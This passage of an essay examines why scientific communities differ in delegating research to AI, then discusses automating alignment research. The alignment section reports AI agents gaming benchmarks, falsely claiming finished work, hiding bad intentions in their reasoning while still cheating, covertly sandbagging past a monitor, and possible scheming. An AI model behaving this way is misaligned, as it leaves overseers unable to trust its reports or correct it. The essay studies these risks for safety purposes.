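| Test | What people supplied | Human standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem and a score to improve | Best expert attempt with the same computing | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Owen and Bye | A problem and a score, but the method had to be new | One successful published method | 15% of its gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | A paper good enough for a leading conference | Two rejections |

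Better models explain only part of the difference. The reviewers rejected Opus 4.8's papers, but in TasteVal it was 84% as efficient as the best experts. It did almost as well when it also wrote and ran its own code.

How much the agents had to come up with on their own seems to matter more. TasteVal gave them a problem and a reliable score within minutes, and they could do well by combining known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model examine 540 of the agents' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Epoch AI's test also provided a score but required a new method. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

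Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score mattered by hiding it in four of their problems. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems. The comparison is also unfair to the model because the experts could see the score.

A lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation, however. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that seemed to remember the published method from their training, and they still failed to match it. Fable 5's result may also be a poor measure of the best that AI can do because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

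The human work used for comparison also differs a great deal. TasteVal's experts had 40 hours of computing, while the two conference papers took months of work. Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time would probably not invent anything as good. Epoch AI's result shows that a company can't yet rely on these models for such inventions, but not that the models are worse than a typical researcher.

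Together, the tests support delegating to AI not yet whole projects but experiments towards a known goal, provided that someone checks for lucky results. OpenAI's researchers already work in much this way.

### Why people automate work they fear

Field and colleagues asked participants about the dangers of automating AI research, but did not directly ask why anyone who feared it would carry on. Their interviews and the companies' statements suggest several reasons.

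The most obvious reason to automate AI research is competition. A company that automates its research first could improve its models faster than its rivals. Twelve of the 25 participants thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves to protect this advantage. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), a forum post, argues that anyone trying to win the race has little reason yet to automate anything else, except to raise or earn money.

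Speed also attracts individual researchers, whose own time limits how much they can try, and it creates pressure to hand more work to agents. If agents did 90% of a project instantly, it would still take a tenth as long as before, because people would have to do the rest. One professor told Field and colleagues that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would then try to remove them "by all means". The tests above suggest that this will be difficult, since the remaining work includes the judgement that agents lack.

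Delegation is also easy to try in AI research because researchers can often score a new model automatically. TasteVal's scoring usually took less than ten minutes, whereas biologists may have to wait months for an experiment. But agents can still fail when an automatic test is available, as the agents' trouble with inference code shows, and an agent can get a misleading score by rerunning an experiment until it gets lucky.

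Finally, researchers may believe that others will automate AI research anyway, so refusing would give up the benefits without making the world much safer. Participants doubted that rules could solve this problem. One company researcher said verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and others thought knowledge would leak through espionage or staff changing jobs. The belief that others will continue is partly self-fulfilling, because each company's work gives its rivals another reason to continue.

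OpenAI adds the more hopeful reason that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and alignment. It admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Asking for a way to slow down

If competition is the main reason people continue, those who are worried should want a rule that applies to everyone, and many do. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that concern extends well beyond the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, but it can't show what share of employees agree because the signatories selected themselves.

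In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. That same weekend, the company described how much AI was accelerating its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

On 7 August that year, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing used for certain training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow research overall, although it can still keep people from working on the most dangerous system without safeguards.

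Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that automated research would transform society as quickly as many people in the industry expect. In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

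The three essayists also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Experiments by Kirgis and colleagues support the existence of a gap, but all three essayists worked on that study, so it is not independent evidence. It is less clear whether the gap is growing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from both models, Opus 5.0 was about nine times as efficient as the older Opus 4.5, compared with eight times when the score was visible. On the four problems they tested, the newer model had therefore improved about as much without a visible score as with one.

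## Why communities differ: the explanations tested

Many AI researchers delegate experiments to AI even though they consider the automation of their field one of AI's gravest dangers, and many mathematicians object to AI proofs even when a computer has confirmed them. Fear of AI and doubts about its accuracy therefore can't fully explain who delegates and who holds back. Two theories that sociologists developed to compare scientific fields, long before language models existed, suggest other factors to look for.

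### Two theories of how fields differ

In 1984 Richard Whitley proposed comparing fields by two properties. Task uncertainty is how unsure or divided researchers are about which problems are worth solving, how to solve them and what the results mean. Mutual dependence is how much they need one another's methods, results and approval to make a contribution that counts. *Reflexive inertia* (Kaltenbrunner 2015) gives literary studies as an example of low mutual dependence. Literary scholars write books alone. They also hold many different theories and make progress partly by disagreeing, so their task uncertainty is high. Crystallographers have fairly low task uncertainty and high mutual dependence, since they use much the same methods and have to deposit their structures in a shared archive.

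Published papers do differ between fields in roughly this way. *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (2021) found that disagreement is most common in the social sciences and humanities and rarest in physics and mathematics. *An empirical investigation of the Tribes and their Territories* (Colavizza, Franssen and van Leeuwen, 2018) tested a related theory on ten specialisms. Articles in classics averaged 1.1 authors, compared with 7.5 in neuroscience, and papers in the humanities shared fewer references and less vocabulary. But neither study directly measured Whitley's two properties, which are hard to measure, and *Scientific fields as epistemic regimes* (Gläser, Laudel and colleagues, 2018) used his framework only as the starting point for a new one.

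Low task uncertainty should make delegation easier, because people can say exactly what they want done. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* similarly recommends that social scientists delegate work they can codify and protect judgement they can't put into words. But mathematicians agree more than almost anyone on what counts as a correct result, so they would be among the keenest to delegate if task uncertainty were all that mattered.

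In *Epistemic Cultures*, Karin Knorr Cetina (1999) compared how particle physicists and molecular biologists produce knowledge and decide what justifies a claim. She called a field's way of doing this its epistemic culture. The physicists put great effort into understanding their detector and its errors. When an experiment fails, molecular biologists are more likely to vary the procedure until something works, often without finding out what went wrong the first time. Her essay *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* takes its title from this contrast.

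A biologist with that habit can try an AlphaFold prediction and keep it if it fits her X-ray data, whereas a particle physicist might first want to know where the program's errors come from. This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have compared the two groups' willingness to delegate. The concept of epistemic cultures is also hard to use for predictions about a field that no sociologist has observed.

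### Six explanations

More specific explanations are easier to test. Each of these six could be false. Communities delegate more:

1. where results are cheap to check;
2. where people want the answer more than an understanding of it;
3. where errors cost little;
4. where careers do not rest on the delegated task;
5. where the community controls the tool and the test of it;
6. where members are young or already use AI.

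In the table, "fits" means that a community delegates research to AI where the explanation's condition is met, or holds back where it isn't. "Medicine" means medical research, not the treatment of patients.

| Explanation | Structural biology | Mathematics | Qualitative social research | Medicine | AI research | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Mixed | Against | Fits | Against | Fits | Incomplete |
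| Answer over understanding | Fits | Fits | Fits | Probably fits | Mixed | Best supported |
| Cheap errors | Fits | Against | Against | Against | Against | Works for tasks, fails for fields |
| Careers | Mixed | Mixed | Fits | Unknown | Against | Pushes both ways |
| Control | Mixed | Fits | Against | Unknown | Fits | Plays some part |
| Youth and familiarity | Unknown | Mixed | Unknown | Mixed | Fits | Weak for youth, unclear for use |

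The verdicts are judgement calls. Some of the explanations came from looking at these same communities, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### Cheap checking

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why the effort of checking can matter so much. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours and AI gets it right 80% of the time. If she can catch any mistake with an hour of checking, delegating takes her three hours on average, because she spends that hour and has a one-in-five chance of spending ten more redoing the work. If checking takes nine hours, the average rises to eleven, and she should do the task herself. The break-even point is eight hours of checking. Near a threshold like this, a slightly better AI model can abruptly switch people from doing a task to delegating it, so two communities whose tasks take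 almost the same time to do and to check might behave very differently.

The explanation that communities are more willing to hand work to AI when they can check its results fits AI research well, because researchers can often score a new model within minutes. It also fits reflexive qualitative research, where there is no correct reading of an interview to check the AI's reading against.

Structural biology fits less neatly with the idea that researchers hand work to AI when they can easily check the results. Confirming a predicted protein shape by experiment can take as much work as finding the shape without AlphaFold. A crystallographer who is already collecting X-ray data can check a prediction easily, but most biologists can't. They rely on the program's confidence scores and its record in blind tests, so they can easily check the tool in general but not each result.

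Medical researchers were the most willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses, even though their experiments are expensive. This is weak evidence against the explanation that communities hand more research over to AI when its output is cheap to check, because the differences between fields were small and researchers can agree to test an idea without relying on it.

### What understanding adds

Mathematics is hard to reconcile with the idea that communities accept AI more readily when its results are easy to check. Lean can check a proof of any length with almost no human effort, yet thousands of mathematicians have signed statements of concern about AI.

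Most AI proofs may not be easy to check. Lean had verified less than a quarter of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, and people still had to check the rest. But the difficulty of checking can't have been the main worry of the Fields medallists, who complained that companies were supplying solutions without understanding. Faster checking would give mathematicians more proofs they don't understand.

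Researchers are also less willing to hand a task to AI when doing it themselves would teach them something they want to learn. Growing crystals teaches a biologist little about what a protein does in the cell, so she loses little by starting from an AI-predicted structure. Many mathematicians, however, think they come to understand a subject by searching for proofs, and reflexive qualitative researchers think the same about coding their own interviews.

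The two conditions together also explain differences within mathematics. Hales and Scholze gladly delegated checking, from which they had little more to learn. Young mathematicians at MIT and elsewhere likewise used AI much more often to look for errors than to generate complete proofs.

Thurston claimed in 1994, when no AI system could have written mathematicians' papers, that mathematicians want understanding. His claim doesn't rest on their resistance to AI, so using it to explain that resistance isn't circular. The evidence for medicine is much weaker. We might expect medical researchers to value answers over understanding, because a drug can help patients before anyone knows how it works, but these surveys didn't ask them.

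The wish to understand only partly explains what happens in AI research. Many AI researchers fear that people will lose their understanding of AI, but AI companies keep automating research because their rivals do. Many young mathematicians have also delegated some proving, although most of those who use AI dislike it. The wish to understand seems to be a better predictor of how people feel about delegating than of whether they do it.

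Some statistical evidence comes from outside science. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about AI agents in 45 situations, with each person judging one situation from each of nine areas of life. People who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation, even after the analysis accounted for factors such as trust in the agent and expected savings. Fulfilment isn't the same as understanding, but both come from doing a task oneself, so people lose them by delegating it.

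Job titles may not reliably predict who feels this way. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) concludes that the costs depend on how engineers relate to particular activities, not just on their role. Mathematicians differ in the same way, since at least one respondent to the MIT survey just wanted to know the answers.

### Experiments on subjective and objective tasks

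A simpler explanation would be that people distrust algorithms for subjective tasks. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, people saw advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, the click rate was 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm. For dating advice, the rates were 2.1% and 0.5%.

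Another experiment let participants rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index and changed only how the task was described. Participants relied on the algorithm less if they had read that share prices depend on feelings and intuition than if they had read that prices depend on numerical indicators. This difference disappeared when they also read that algorithms could make art and music and understand emotions. Reliance under the "feelings" description then nearly doubled, from 0.22 to 0.41 on the measure used.

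This is good evidence that people can distrust algorithms with a task because it seems subjective, but the finding doesn't transfer easily to researchers. Castelo and colleagues found that consumers saw data analysis as very objective and thought algorithms did it better than human experts. Yet the PhD students in the *Nature* survey were less comfortable using AI for data analysis than for summarising literature, which surely leaves more room for opinion. Angelini and Lyrvall consider their results consistent with the subjectivity account, but note that the survey did not measure how subjective students thought each task was. A likely reason for the difference is that consumers only want good advice, while PhD students have to answer for their analysis and are supposed to be learning to do it themselves.

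Later research on the public found little or no average aversion to AI. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no systematic preference for human answers. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion varies by context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

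MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another analysis, covering more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal treatment. In one example from research, people preferred a human to run an experiment with human participants because AI hadn't proved competent at it, even though the task may not need much of a personal touch. Better models should remove that kind of reluctance, but they might not remove all reluctance. In the 2023 to 2024 survey, respondents who imagined a perfectly reliable model were still lukewarm about letting it analyse data or develop ideas.

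### The cost of errors

Within a field, people seem to delegate more when mistakes matter less. In the experiments by Castelo and colleagues, consumers relied less on algorithms when the stakes were high. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) reports that participants, who described their thoughts aloud as they worked, kept AI to low-stakes tasks.

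The pattern nearly reverses between fields. A mistake in pure mathematics or in a study of 20 nurses rarely injures anyone, yet some of the firmest opponents of delegation work in these fields. Medical researchers, who study matters of life and death, were slightly more receptive than others. AI researchers delegate their work even though many of them think it could end in catastrophe.

A task can have low stakes even in a high-stakes field, which explains much of the difference between communities. A medical researcher who tests a bad hypothesis from AI wastes money, but no patient takes a drug because of it until many other people have examined the evidence. When AI output affects patients more directly, doctors are warier. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reports considerable scepticism about AI tools in clinical practice, partly because it is unclear whether there is a consensus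 that they are safe. Attitudes to automated AI research are harder to explain this way, because the feared harm comes from the whole project and would hardly affect a decision about any one experiment.

Checking also matters less when errors do little harm. In the ten-hour example, delegating with a check takes three hours on average. If the researcher skips the check, one result in five will be wrong, so skipping it is better whenever an unnoticed error would cause her less than 15 hours of trouble. A community may therefore delegate tasks that nobody can check if errors in them do little harm.

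### Careers and control

Experimental structural biologists kept doing the experiments their careers depend on, and reflexive researchers want to keep doing the interpretation they publish. But researchers who predicted protein structures had built their careers on the task AlphaFold took over, and they accepted its success more readily than anyone. AI researchers, too, gave up writing code, which used to fill much of their working day.

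Careers can also push people towards AI. Young mathematicians told Brandenberger and colleagues that they used it to keep up with rivals, and an AI company may lose its lead if its staff refuse to delegate. A person whose job depends on a task may want nobody to automate it and still automate it herself once others have begun. Careers are not the only reason for resistance either, because Fields medallists have little left to prove and 25 of them signed the statement. (They may still worry about their students' careers.)

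Control over the tool and the test seems to affect how a community receives a result. Biologists didn't build AlphaFold 2, but they ran the contest it won, and DeepMind soon released the code and a free database. Whitley's theory helps explain why the contest existed. Fields with high mutual dependence and low task uncertainty tend to build shared digital resources, and the contest required researchers to agree on what a good prediction was. Mathematicians had a shared proof checker, Lean, but OpenAI alone chose which problems to attempt and what to reveal about its failures, and Wilton objected to this.

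Control doesn't explain the outright refusals, however. Qualitative researchers can run some models on their own computers, but the open letter rejects those too. Weinreich would presumably not change his mind about AI in mathematics if a university owned the model.

### Youth and familiarity

Bao and colleagues provide the most direct test of the age explanation among scientists. Their estimate implies that someone 30 years into a research career is only about 0.07 points less willing to pursue an AI hypothesis than someone five years in, compared with a quarter-point gap between medical researchers and social scientists. Citation rank mattered more than academic age, mainly in social science. Young mathematicians also show little enthusiasm for AI. Age may explain differences in AI use better than differences in attitudes toward it.

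Familiarity with AI is harder to assess. Angelini and Lyrvall found that PhD students who often used AI were less likely to be uncomfortable with it across the board, and Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it. But people who like AI are more likely to try it, so neither result shows that using AI makes people more willing. Experience with AI also does not clearly explain why medicine is receptive, because scientists who had published more work involving AI were no more willing to pursue AI-generated ideas.

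### Explanations that nobody can yet separate

No study seems to have tested all six explanations on the same researchers. Bao and colleagues come closest, but they measured nothing about careers, control or the wish to understand, and they left out most of mathematics and computing. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes a framework by Lubars and Tan in which willingness to delegate depends on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. These factors overlap with several of the six explanations, and researchers could use the framework to ask mathematicians and biologists the same questions about each of their tasks.

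Several explanations will remain hard to separate until someone tests them against each other. Mathematicians get understanding, enjoyment and jobs from proving theorems, so a graduate student's resistance to AI could reflect any of these. Interviewing retired mathematicians could help, since they have no career to protect. In qualitative research, results are hard to check and interpretation is also the point of the work, and either could explain the refusal to hand it to AI. In AI research, an automatic score is an easy check, a test that the researchers control and often the thing they are trying to improve.

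AI may also be changing the properties that Whitley used to compare fields. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) studied statements of who did what in 117,211 articles published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, fewer co-authors shared each task than the earlier trend would suggest, and each author did a narrower range of tasks. Researchers may now need their co-authors less because they can turn to AI, although the study does not identify which teams used it. If so, low dependence on colleagues could be a result of delegating to AI as well as a cause of it. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before, while teams of long-standing collaborators mostly divided work as before.

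## Alignment researchers and the automation of alignment research

Alignment research meets only some of the conditions that encourage other fields to delegate work to AI. Researchers can score some of the work automatically, as they can in much other AI research, but errors could do great harm, and part of the work consists of arguments that no experiment will settle soon. Still, AI companies have planned for years to have AI do alignment research.

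### The plan since 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help people solve every other alignment problem. A year later, OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, a deadline of mid-2027 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike explained that the team would train an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

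OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic, where he still works on automating alignment research.

OpenAI and Anthropic both still plan, in some form, to use AI for alignment research. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, write that OpenAI will need AI systems "to iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment. They think AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. In September, OpenAI warned that it could not assume alignment would keep pace with AI's capabilities. In Anthropic's more ambitious version of the plan, Claude might align its stronger successors directly, once it is better at alignment research than the best people.

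*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of automated alignment research in which people and AI agents study the next generation of agents and estimate how likely it is to be dangerous. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after them. A mistake in one assessment could therefore affect all the later ones.

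### Scores, experiments and arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes work that improves a number, work that resembles ordinary science, and conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. (Carlsmith worked at the funder Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic.)

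Weak-to-strong training is an example of work with a number. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and researchers imitate this by having a weak model supervise a strong one. Suppose the task is to guess which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on the correct answers. Researchers train it on the weak model's guesses instead, mistakes included, and it gets 65%. It has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the two models, so its score is 0.25. In general, the score is

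(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Anyone can calculate this without understanding the training method.

Other experiments have results that are hard to interpret. Carlsmith mentions one by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to show bad intentions in the reasoning it writes down before answering. The reasoning then looked innocent, but the model kept cheating at its tasks. A researcher who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that the training worked. Someone has to consider that the training may have changed only the reasoning, and think of a measurement that would test this, such as how often the model still cheats. Experts may disagree for a while about what a result means, but they can run more experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating this kind of work in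 biology and physics.

Deciding whether a model is safe overall is partly a conceptual task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Invented numbers show how much a shared assumption could weaken this evidence. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the model is scheming at 50%. A safe model would pass all ten studies, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer can put the risk at about 0.1%. But suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model would pass every study. The risk is then about 9%, even though each study may be sound on its own terms.

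People have to argue about how likely the theory is to be wrong, because the developer can't look up that 10% and releasing the model to find out would defeat the purpose of the assessment. Carlsmith groups such questions with philosophy and predictions about the future, where disagreements often last indefinitely.

### Two experiments by Anthropic

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents came up with ideas, tested them and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97 at predicting which chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and reached 0.23.

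This comparison favours the agents. The two people were tuning four published methods rather than inventing their own, and the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, which let them adapt to the test. How well the agents' methods work on new problems is better evidence. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it improved results by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's own judgements well enough, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models used to develop them.

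The agents also cheated. On the mathematics questions they noticed that the most common answer was usually right and chose it, and on the coding questions they ran the code to see whether it worked. Both tricks raise the score without showing anything about how a weak model can supervise a strong one. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to prevent them, the agents found others.

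In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten common faults in language models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, training for about half an hour per attempt. The study used three to five benchmarks for each fault and scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result.

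| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how people score its work | 96% |
| Deception | States something false under pressure although it has the right answer | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its answer | 60% |
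| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes methods whose results vary widely across benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

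These results transferred better than April's. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and refine their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while leaving the model's general abilities intact, a problem the researchers might have fixed if they had seen the results. Anthropic's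 summary compares the agents' average of 85% on deception with 20% for the human proposals, but Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat any of this as a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same score that the researchers report, and it picked the best of more than 50 attempts. The released model's training also had to address problems outside the ten faults.

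Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark can show whether a fix works. That is true, but people still have to judge whether a benchmark for deception measures the deception they are worried about. A new or very rare fault may have no benchmark at all. Agents may also find it much harder to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, as they had to in the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected.

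### Can people outsource work they can't judge?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2023 that the main obstacle would be the people asking for the work. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert can't get the client to see that this is impossible. Wentworth's argument goes roughly like this:

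1. People who don't understand a subject ask the wrong questions and misread the answers.
2. They also can't distinguish a real expert from a confident fraud, so they can't reliably train an AI system to do expert work.
3. When they get bad work, they don't notice, so they can't improve matters by trial and error.
4. Nobody yet understands how to align AI much smarter than people, so anyone who outsources that problem will be an ignorant client.

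He gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. Researchers inspect the model and find that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model was only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The example fits the models of 2023 better than today's, but it is still easy to make the same mistake of ruling out one kind of failure and trusting everything else.

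Wentworth proposes that the clients become experts themselves, especially in the hardest parts of the problem. He thinks even partial understanding would help.

The usual reply is that people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done. A review published below Wentworth's essay argues that an idea is easier to understand than to invent. The reviewer adds that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment could never convince anybody else, but concedes that a reckless company might ask its own AI for advice and go ahead with a reckless plan.

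This reply works well for proposals that people can test, but less well when the question is whether something is missing. If a model points out a flaw in a safety argument, a researcher can usually confirm it, but if the model finds no flaws, she can't confirm that there are none. Wentworth therefore seems right about conceptual work and too pessimistic about the rest. People already knew how to measure the faults in the August experiment, and the agents made progress on them without anyone first becoming an expert in superintelligence.

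### Starting with the work people can check

Carlsmith's more hopeful argument depends on this difference. He thinks making superintelligence safe could require a huge amount of work very quickly, and human researchers are too few and too slow to do it all. But the first automated researchers only need to match the best human experts, which should be easier to achieve and check than aligning a superintelligence. People could start by automating experimental research, where results are easier to evaluate, and do a great deal of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

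For example, researchers could test whether physicists from other specialties, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can reach recent string theory results with the help of a model that has never seen those results. A method that works in many such tests might also help people judge alignment arguments.

Carlsmith expects businesses to work hard on similar problems, because they also want AI to do biology and other work that is hard to evaluate. He finds this only partly reassuring, because a company whose AI gives it bad advice about training can usually try again, but it may not get a second chance after releasing a dangerous model that it believed was safe. He concludes that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but could easily fail for lack of time, data or money even if they solve the problem of evaluation.

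Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI-written alignment research could mislead people badly even if no model ever tries to deceive them. Training rewards a model for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those people miss. Some will also be errors that no human would make. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. And because the agents share the same training, they may all make the same mistake.

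Physicists gave up their mistaken belief in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, because experiments eventually contradicted it. But alignment researchers can't safely wait until a model is released to discover that they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues also examine methods that split a hard judgement into easier ones, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. They find that none deals satisfactorily with evidence that shares hidden assumptions. This finding is more persuasive because one co-author, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent the debate method.

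Their proposals for further research are nevertheless close to Carlsmith's. They too want to give non-experts an AI system and a finished piece of research that the system hasn't seen, and measure how well they do. The two sides disagree mainly about how far success on questions with known answers would carry over to questions without them, and neither has much evidence yet.

### Poor ability and poor work on purpose

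An AI system might produce bad alignment research because it isn't good enough or because it does poor work on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues set the second possibility aside.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, makes a related distinction in a 2026 forum comment between AI systems that don't try very hard because they are more concerned with appearing to succeed, and systems that try hard but make innocent mistakes. He thinks the innocent mistakes may be the more serious problem. People can see a lack of effort even in easy, everyday tasks, so they will probably work on fixing it. Once that is fixed, AI systems might seem well aligned but still produce solutions to hard problems that look good to everyone, including the systems themselves, and are wrong.

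There is already plenty of evidence that models cut corners. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that, on coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to get another chance at a high score, much like the agents in Epoch AI's test. Better scoring could correct a model that cheats to raise its score, but it might not correct one that sabotages the research.

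Evidence on deliberate sabotage comes mainly from tests in which researchers tell a model to underperform. In *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025), Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic found that models could sometimes do this on research tasks without a monitoring model noticing. This shows that the models had some ability to underperform covertly, but not that they would do so without being told to.

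Carlsmith thinks the possibility of scheming makes success in other fields less reassuring, because a model could do excellent biology and poor alignment research. People would also need stricter checks, since a review that catches honest mistakes might miss deliberately hidden ones. A scheming model could also withhold good ideas, leaving nothing to check. Developers might be lucky and never get such a model, or they might detect and prevent the scheming. Carlsmith also considers trying to get good research out of a scheming model, but finds that option "quite scary".

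Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating in August, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not.

### What alignment researchers would hand over

None of the surveys described earlier reported alignment researchers' answers separately, and Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about AI research in general. Anthropic has surveyed its research staff about how they use Claude, and Bowkis and colleagues mention this as a way to include staff opinion in a safety assessment. Asking people how they use Claude is different from asking which parts of their own work they want to keep. The main evidence of alignment researchers' willingness to delegate is therefore what they publish, and those who publish on automation are probably not typical.

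Researchers who build these agents want to hand over well-defined problems first. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising ideas than people to work on them, and that time spent on well-defined problems is time not spent on vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more. They expect people to spend more of their time designing good tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

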